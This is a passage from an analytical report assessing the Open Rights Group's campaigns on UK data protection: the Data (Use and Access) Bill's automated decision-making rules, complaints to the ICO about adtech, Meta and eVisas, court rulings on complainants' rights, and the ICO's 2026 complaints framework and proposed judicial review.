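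Clement-Jones argued that having to record a reason makes officers think before opening a police record. He noted that the Metropolitan Police had investigated more than 100 staff over inappropriate access to information about Sarah Everard, whom a serving officer had murdered. Jones replied that anyone misusing a database would not record the true reason, and that dropping the requirement could save 1.5 million police hours a year. Police systems would still log the time of access and, where possible, who had looked. Her point about dishonest officers is fair, but it does not rebut the argument that the requirement deters casual misuse.

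At report stage on 21 January 2025, the only vote on ADM was on a Conservative amendment to add five general principles for AI. The amendment lost by 112 votes to 79, according to the debate on Parallel Parliament, which republishes Hansard. ORG had not asked for it, and Clement-Jones doubted that it belonged in the bill. He then moved to delete Clause 80, but said he was doing so to get assurances about a code of practice. Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised to require the ICO to write a code on AI and solely automated decisions, and Clement-Jones withdrew his amendment.

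ORG repeated its demands to MPs in February. More than 350 supporters wrote to their MPs about the bill, and over 1,300 people signed a petition to protect the right to challenge automated decisions. Neither figure is large for an organisation with an email list of 40,000. Clause 80 became section 80 of the Act, so Parliament heard ORG's main demands but did not meet them.

The code was a concession, because Jones had told the committee in December that the bill did not need to require one. Most of the credit belongs to the peers who asked for it. Kidron had wanted a code on children and AI since the DPDI Bill, and Clement-Jones had negotiated with ministers between the two stages. In its briefings, ORG had asked the government to drop Clause 80, not to add a code. ORG may have contributed indirectly by helping Clement-Jones argue against the clause.

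### The code and the next review

Vallance called the code an early priority and said both Houses would have to approve the regulations requiring it. Ministers made those regulations on 16 April 2026, ten months after Royal Assent, and they came into force on 12 May, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026). The regulations were subject to a weaker form of scrutiny than Vallance had described. UK Parliament's *Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2026) lists them under the "made negative" procedure, in which regulations stand unless either House votes to annul them.

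The law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected the code later in 2026. The ICO was still preparing it in mid-August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), six months after the new ADM rules took effect. The code matters most for what counts as meaningful human involvement, which the Act leaves largely to guidance and future regulations.

The government has started to consider changing the law again. On 15 July 2026 the technology department published *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026), a call for evidence to help it decide between more guidance, targeted changes and "more fundamental reform". The call closed on 9 September. According to Crick's summary in *An open call for evidence on UK data regulation and AI* (2026), the department's premise is that the existing framework suits separate decisions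 about data better than AI systems that work through long supply chains. In *Data law* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke takes the call as a sign that further reform may follow.

ORG may find the next bill harder to influence. The need to keep EU adequacy restrained the DUA Bill more than any campaign did, and the current adequacy decisions do not expire until 2031. The Commission can withdraw them earlier if UK standards fall too far, but ministers no longer have a renewal only months away, as they did in 2025.

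## Pressure on the Information Commissioner's Office

The ICO backed ORG in the immigration case, but since 2018 ORG has been pressing the regulator to use its powers. It has complained about advertising companies, Meta and the Home Office, gone to a tribunal when the ICO closed a complaint, and campaigned for Parliament to reform the regulator.

### The online advertising complaint

On 12 September 2018, Jim Killock and Michael Veale, a lecturer in digital rights at University College London, complained to the ICO about real-time bidding, the automated auction that fills advertising space on websites. When someone opens a page, advertising software sends details about them to potential advertisers, who bid to show them an advert. The losing bidders receive the data too. The complaint concerned Google and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body that runs a widely used bidding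 system. Killock and Veale asked for an investigation of the whole industry rather than a remedy for themselves.

The ICO took the complaint seriously at first. The Upper Tribunal's decision in *James Killock and Michael Veale v ICO, EW v ICO* (2021) describes what followed. ICO staff met Killock and Veale in January 2019, and in June the ICO published a report that essentially accepted their concerns. The report found that one visit to a website could expose a person's data to hundreds of organisations, and it promised a further review in six months. In January 2020 the ICO said that formal action might be necessary. It paused the investigation in May because of the pandemic and closed the complaint in August. It told them the outcome was that their complaint had "assisted and informed the ICO's broader regulatory approach". It restarted the industry investigation in January 2021.

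The evidence that ORG influenced the 2019 report is unusually good. In July 2019 the ICO wrote to the complainants' lawyers that the complaint and its supporting documents had been "central to shaping the ICO's plans". The letter was partly meant to reassure lawyers who were pressing for more, and the ICO says web tracking had been a priority since early 2018, before the complaint. Even so, regulators seldom credit a complaint in writing, and "contributory" is a fair grade for ORG's influence on the report.

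The report did not lead to the enforcement Open Rights Group (ORG) wanted. In *Our Adtech challenge*, written after the tribunal ruled in November 2021, ORG said that "the end of tracking seems nigh" and that its complaint had played a critical role. That prediction was premature, as ORG's website still campaigns against advertisers who auction people's data. ORG also suggested that the ruling had spurred the ICO to publish another advertising report the same day. The ICO must have written that report before the ruling, although the pending case may have encouraged it to do so.

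ORG helped coordinate similar complaints in more than 20 countries. By late 2021 the Belgian regulator had provisionally found the IAB's consent system unlawful, which suggests the ICO could have gone further on much the same evidence.

### What a complainant is owed

Killock and Veale went to the tribunal in October 2020 to make the ICO reopen their complaint. They argued that the ICO had reached no real outcome, because it had never decided whether anyone had infringed Killock's or Veale's own rights. The ICO replied that they had not made a proper complaint, since they wanted an audit of an industry.

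The tribunal rejected the ICO's argument, so a person can complain about a practice that also affects millions of others. It also held that the tribunal, not the ICO, decides whether the ICO has taken appropriate steps. But it refused to reopen the complaint. Local Government Lawyer reports that the tribunal treated the ICO's decision to stop handling the complaint as an outcome. The tribunal said Killock and Veale should have sought judicial review if they thought that outcome was wrong. According to Global Data Review, they had also applied too late.

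Another applicant in the same judgment, a young person known as EW, had more success. A council had refused EW's requests for personal data. David Erdos, the legal scholar who commented on the immigration case, writes on the law blog Inforrm that the tribunal gave the ICO 14 days to start asking the council why and two months to finish. The tribunal remedy can therefore help someone whose complaint the ICO has neglected, but not someone who disagrees with the ICO's answer.

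In *Delo -v- Information Commissioner* (2023), the Court of Appeal considered what counts as an answer to a complaint made to the ICO. Ben Delo had complained that the payments company Wise had not properly answered his request for his data. The ICO told him that Wise had probably complied and took no further action. Delo argued that the ICO had to decide whether Wise had broken the law. Lord Justice Warby, who had ruled for ORG on the immigration exemption two years earlier, disagreed. He held that the ICO had to consider the complaint, but could then choose whether to investigate further and could conclude by saying only whether a breach was likely. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal because it saw "no arguable point of law", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court refuses to hear appeal over responsibilities of Information Commissioner*.

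ORG's own case, *Killock and Veale*, helped the ICO here. Warby approved the tribunal's view in that case that an "outcome" could include closing a complaint and using it to inform a wider investigation. ORG had chosen not to appeal, partly to save resources, and had predicted that later cases would correct the tribunal's errors. Instead, they have mostly confirmed its approach. In *Smith v The Information Commissioner (GDPA)* (2025), the Upper Tribunal judge preferred that approach to the High Court's narrower view in *Delo*.

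### Test and Trace, LiveRamp, Meta and eVisas

ORG got a quicker result in 2020 by threatening the government with legal action instead of relying on the regulator. In May, England's Test and Trace programme began collecting contact and health details from people with Covid-19 and the people they had met. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before an organisation starts high-risk work like this. After ORG's lawyers threatened judicial review, the Department of Health and Social Care admitted in July that it had launched the programme without one. ORG can take most of the credit for that admission, though the programme continued. ORG blamed the ICO for not holding the department to account, and its current campaign page, *Reset the ICO*, still accuses the regulator of acting as a "critical friend" to government.

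In 2024 ORG complained to the ICO and the French regulator about LiveRamp, an American company that links records about the same person so that advertisers can target that person across websites and devices. The complaint does not appear to have led to any public action by the ICO.

Meta planned to train AI on the posts of Facebook and Instagram users unless they objected. It paused the plan in June 2024 after regulators raised concerns, and in July ORG complained to the ICO, asking it to stop the plan permanently. In September the ICO let Meta proceed after it had simplified the objection form and given users longer to respond. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) lists Meta among the companies whose AI products changed because of the regulator's work. ORG had wanted Meta to ask users' permission first, so an easier opt-out met little of its demand. Other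 campaigners had already objected before ORG complained.

ORG had campaigned since 2024 against eVisas, which are online immigration records. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reports that in April 2026 critics accused the ICO of delaying a decision on whether to open a formal investigation. The Home Office had received 116,011 eVisa enquiries from the public between April and October 2025, and 81,461 of them concerned errors that it then had to address. The ICO had found a breach in the case of one man whose account showed an expired student visa instead of his new spouse visa for almost half a year. Such a finding may help one person but does not fix the system. A court dismissed a separate judicial review of the scheme.

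### Has enforcement collapsed?

ORG sees these cases as part of a general failure to enforce the law, an argument it made in its *Alternative ICO Annual Report* for 2023–24. In November 2025, more than 70 organisations and experts asked MPs to investigate a "collapse in enforcement activity".

ORG's most striking statistic is weaker than it looks. Its campaign page says that in 2024 the ICO took "regulatory action" in one case out of 25,582 complaints. The ICO's totals are much higher, at 39,721 complaints for 2023/24 and 42,315 for 2024/25, and the page does not explain the difference. Formal action is also only one possible result. The ICO can instead tell an organisation to hand over someone's data or correct it, which may be all the complainant wanted.

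Erdos makes a stronger case, because he compares the ICO with its own past and with other regulators. The ICO issued two fines under the UK GDPR in 2024/25, compared with more than 200 in countries such as Germany and Spain. The value of its fines had fallen from a peak of almost £40 million in 2020/21. From 2022 it largely stopped fining public bodies and relied on reprimands, which have no direct legal effect. It has issued fewer reprimands too since 2023. The share of complaints that it failed to assess and answer within 90 days rose from 15.2 per cent in 2023/24 to 70 per cent in 2024/25.

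The fall in the value of fines is the least reliable of these measures. Two fines, against British Airways and Marriott, made up nearly all of the 2020/21 peak, and in February 2026 the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million. The missed deadlines are harder to excuse because complainants can go to the tribunal after three months without news.

Erdos also suggests that weaker enforcement has made organisations careless about the law, which would help explain why complaints are rising. The timing fits, since complaint numbers were fairly stable until 2023. But John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, said in February 2026 that many other complaints bodies and ombudsmen had seen the same increase. According to Decision Marketing's *Complaints soar but ICO insists ‘we won’t react to noise’*, he expected about 75,000 complaints in 2025/26, nearly twice as many as two years before. Weak enforcement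 may have contributed, but it is unlikely to explain such a sudden jump alone.

Edwards said it would not be "sustainable or responsible" to increase spending on complaints as fast as their number was growing. He argued that investigating everything would mean "reacting to noise instead of making meaningful interventions". This is a reasonable defence of setting priorities, but it doesn't explain why the ICO used its formal powers so little in the cases it did choose.

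ORG has had some sympathy from Parliament but little else. Decision Marketing reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, saw deep "structural failures" at the ICO, though the wording is loose and the phrase may come from the November letter. Either way, this fell short of the inquiry the signatories requested. The government was less receptive. A minister said in an answer of 21 April 2026, listed on Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office* page, that the ICO was independent and had introduced a new complaints framework to deal with its backlog.

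### The complaints framework of 2026

ORG had opposed that framework from the start. The ICO consulted on a draft between August and October 2025, and Open Rights Group (2025) replied that it was unlawful and should go "back to the drawing board". ORG listed judicial reviews when asked what costs it expected. The ICO received 81 responses, made some changes but kept the framework's main idea, and published the final version in early February 2026.

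ICO staff now sort each complaint before deciding whether to give it to a case officer. They first consider how much harm the problem has caused or is likely to cause, and the ICO has published examples.

| Harm | ICO's example | What could change the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | An employer answers a data request two days late, then apologises and supplies a missing document | The delay makes the employee miss a deadline for claiming compensation |
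| Moderate | An employer wrongly tells another employer that someone has a criminal conviction, and corrects it within a month | The person loses a job because of it |
| High | A school emails a child's medical details to all parents by mistake | The email goes only to a small, relevant group and the school quickly contains it |

ORG and the Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings public interest cases, exaggerate when they say that the ICO shelves every complaint it rates as low or moderate. Such a rating makes a detailed investigation less likely but does not rule it out, because staff also have to consider whether the problem affects many people, whether people had any choice about giving their data, and whether enquiries would be in the public interest. The eVisa complaint, for example, seems to meet several of these tests, since the system covers many people who have no alternative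 to it.

The ICO still counts the complaints it records without investigating. Its draft suggested reviewing an organisation after, for example, six complaints in two months. By August 2026 the ICO had set the threshold at 12 in one month, four times that rate. A small letting agency that drew five complaints a month for ignoring requests for data would never reach the threshold, and the ICO might record each complaint without contacting anyone. Respondents to the consultation had raised this problem. The ICO said in *The proposed ‘threshold approach’* that it planned one threshold for all organisations but was looking at ways not to overlook smaller ones. Even when an organisation reaches the threshold, the ICO does not reopen the complaints it has already recorded.

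### The proposed judicial review

On 13 June 2026 the two groups announced a legal challenge in Good Law Project's *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026). Killock was the proposed claimant. His lawyers set out two grounds in Mishcon de Reya's *Proposed Claim for Judicial Review*, the formal letter that precedes a claim. The first is that the framework will foreseeably lead the ICO to handle a significant number of complaints unlawfully. The second is that the framework frustrates the UK GDPR's purpose of giving people a high level of protection.

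Both grounds depend on the difference between sorting a complaint and investigating it. Killock's lawyers accept that the duty to investigate "to the extent appropriate" lets the ICO decide how far to investigate, but say it cannot decide not to investigate at all. They also rely on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *SCHUFA*, the court held that the complaints procedure is not like a petition and must effectively protect the complainant's rights. In *Land Hessen*, it held that a regulator that finds a breach must correct it except in exceptional cases. The lawyers argue that a regulator avoids this duty if it never looks for the breach.

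The main obstacle is *Delo*, in which the Court of Appeal said that once the ICO has received and considered a complaint, it has a "broad discretion as to whether to conduct a further investigation". The ICO can therefore argue that sorting a complaint counts as considering it and that anything more is optional. Killock's lawyers argue that the ICO must at least express "a view about the likelihood" of a breach, because the court said it could stop after doing so. But the court said that such a view was sufficient, and did not clearly say that it was necessary. The EU judgments came after *Delo* and do not bind British courts, so a High Court judge who saw a conflict would have to follow *Delo*. The tribunal in *Smith* did say that *Land Hessen* might have some bearing on future judicial reviews.

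ORG argues more convincingly in its consultation response that *Delo* concerned a complaint with little evidence behind it. The ICO had considered the matter and seen nothing to suggest a breach. In *Killock and Veale*, it had spent well over a year examining the industry. Neither case decided whether the ICO may file away a complaint without making any enquiries when the complaint contains good evidence of a breach. A judge could accept that distinction. ORG would find it easier to argue the point over a real complaint of that kind than in a challenge to the whole framework, because the framework leaves staff free to investigate any case they think deserves it.

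In reply to the letter, the ICO said that its sorting process is an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources. The first point is arguable after *Delo*, but the second is too broad because the tribunal in *Killock and Veale* held that it could decide for itself whether the ICO's steps were appropriate.

The lawyers also asked what proportion of complaints the ICO expected to record without investigation, because its impact assessment gave no estimate. ICO's *IC-517139-S4P7* (2026), an entry in its log of information requests, gives no figures but shows that in June it responded to an eight-part request about the sorting process and withheld some of the information. Complaints recorded without investigation could also include cases where the organisation had obeyed the law or already put things right.

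The groups do not appear to have filed a claim. In June they said they would watch how the ICO handled complaints over the coming months and sue if it kept ignoring valid ones. Waiting puts them at a legal disadvantage, because a claimant must normally seek judicial review within three months, and four had already passed since the ICO published the framework. But someone whose complaint the ICO has recently shelved could have a fresh decision to challenge.

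### A change of Commissioner and the AI developers

Edwards resigned on 19 June 2026, six days after the groups announced their challenge, but ORG's campaign did not cause his resignation. He had stepped back at the end of February during an independent workplace investigation, which found that his behaviour "fell short of the conduct expected from a public official" (ICO, 2026). ORG used the vacancy to call for "a regulator with teeth". Through its Reset the ICO campaign, it also seeks a right of appeal for complainants, a primary duty on the regulator to enforce the law, protection from government interference, limits on staff moving between the regulator and large technology companies, and a right for groups like ORG to bring challenges on the public's behalf. The demand for a right of appeal has some independent support, as the tribunal in *Killock and Veale* said that a review of the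 appeal routes was long overdue.

In October 2026, days after the Information Commission took over from the ICO, the regulator announced results that complicate ORG's claim that it does not act. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. These changes included clearer information for people, better ways for them to use their rights, and tighter checks on the companies' own safeguards. The regulator had chosen 11 developers for supervision in 2025, but paused that work with the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

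These are real results for a regulator that ORG portrays as inactive, and they cover far more people than most complaints could. Stan attributes them to the ICO's two years of scrutiny and does not mention ORG. But the criticism that the ICO avoids formal enforcement still stands, because it obtained most of these results through negotiation, some are still only promises, and the ICO says that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with the law. The ICO had also tried negotiating with the advertising industry in 2019, and by January 2020 it had concluded that "engagement alone will not address all these issues".
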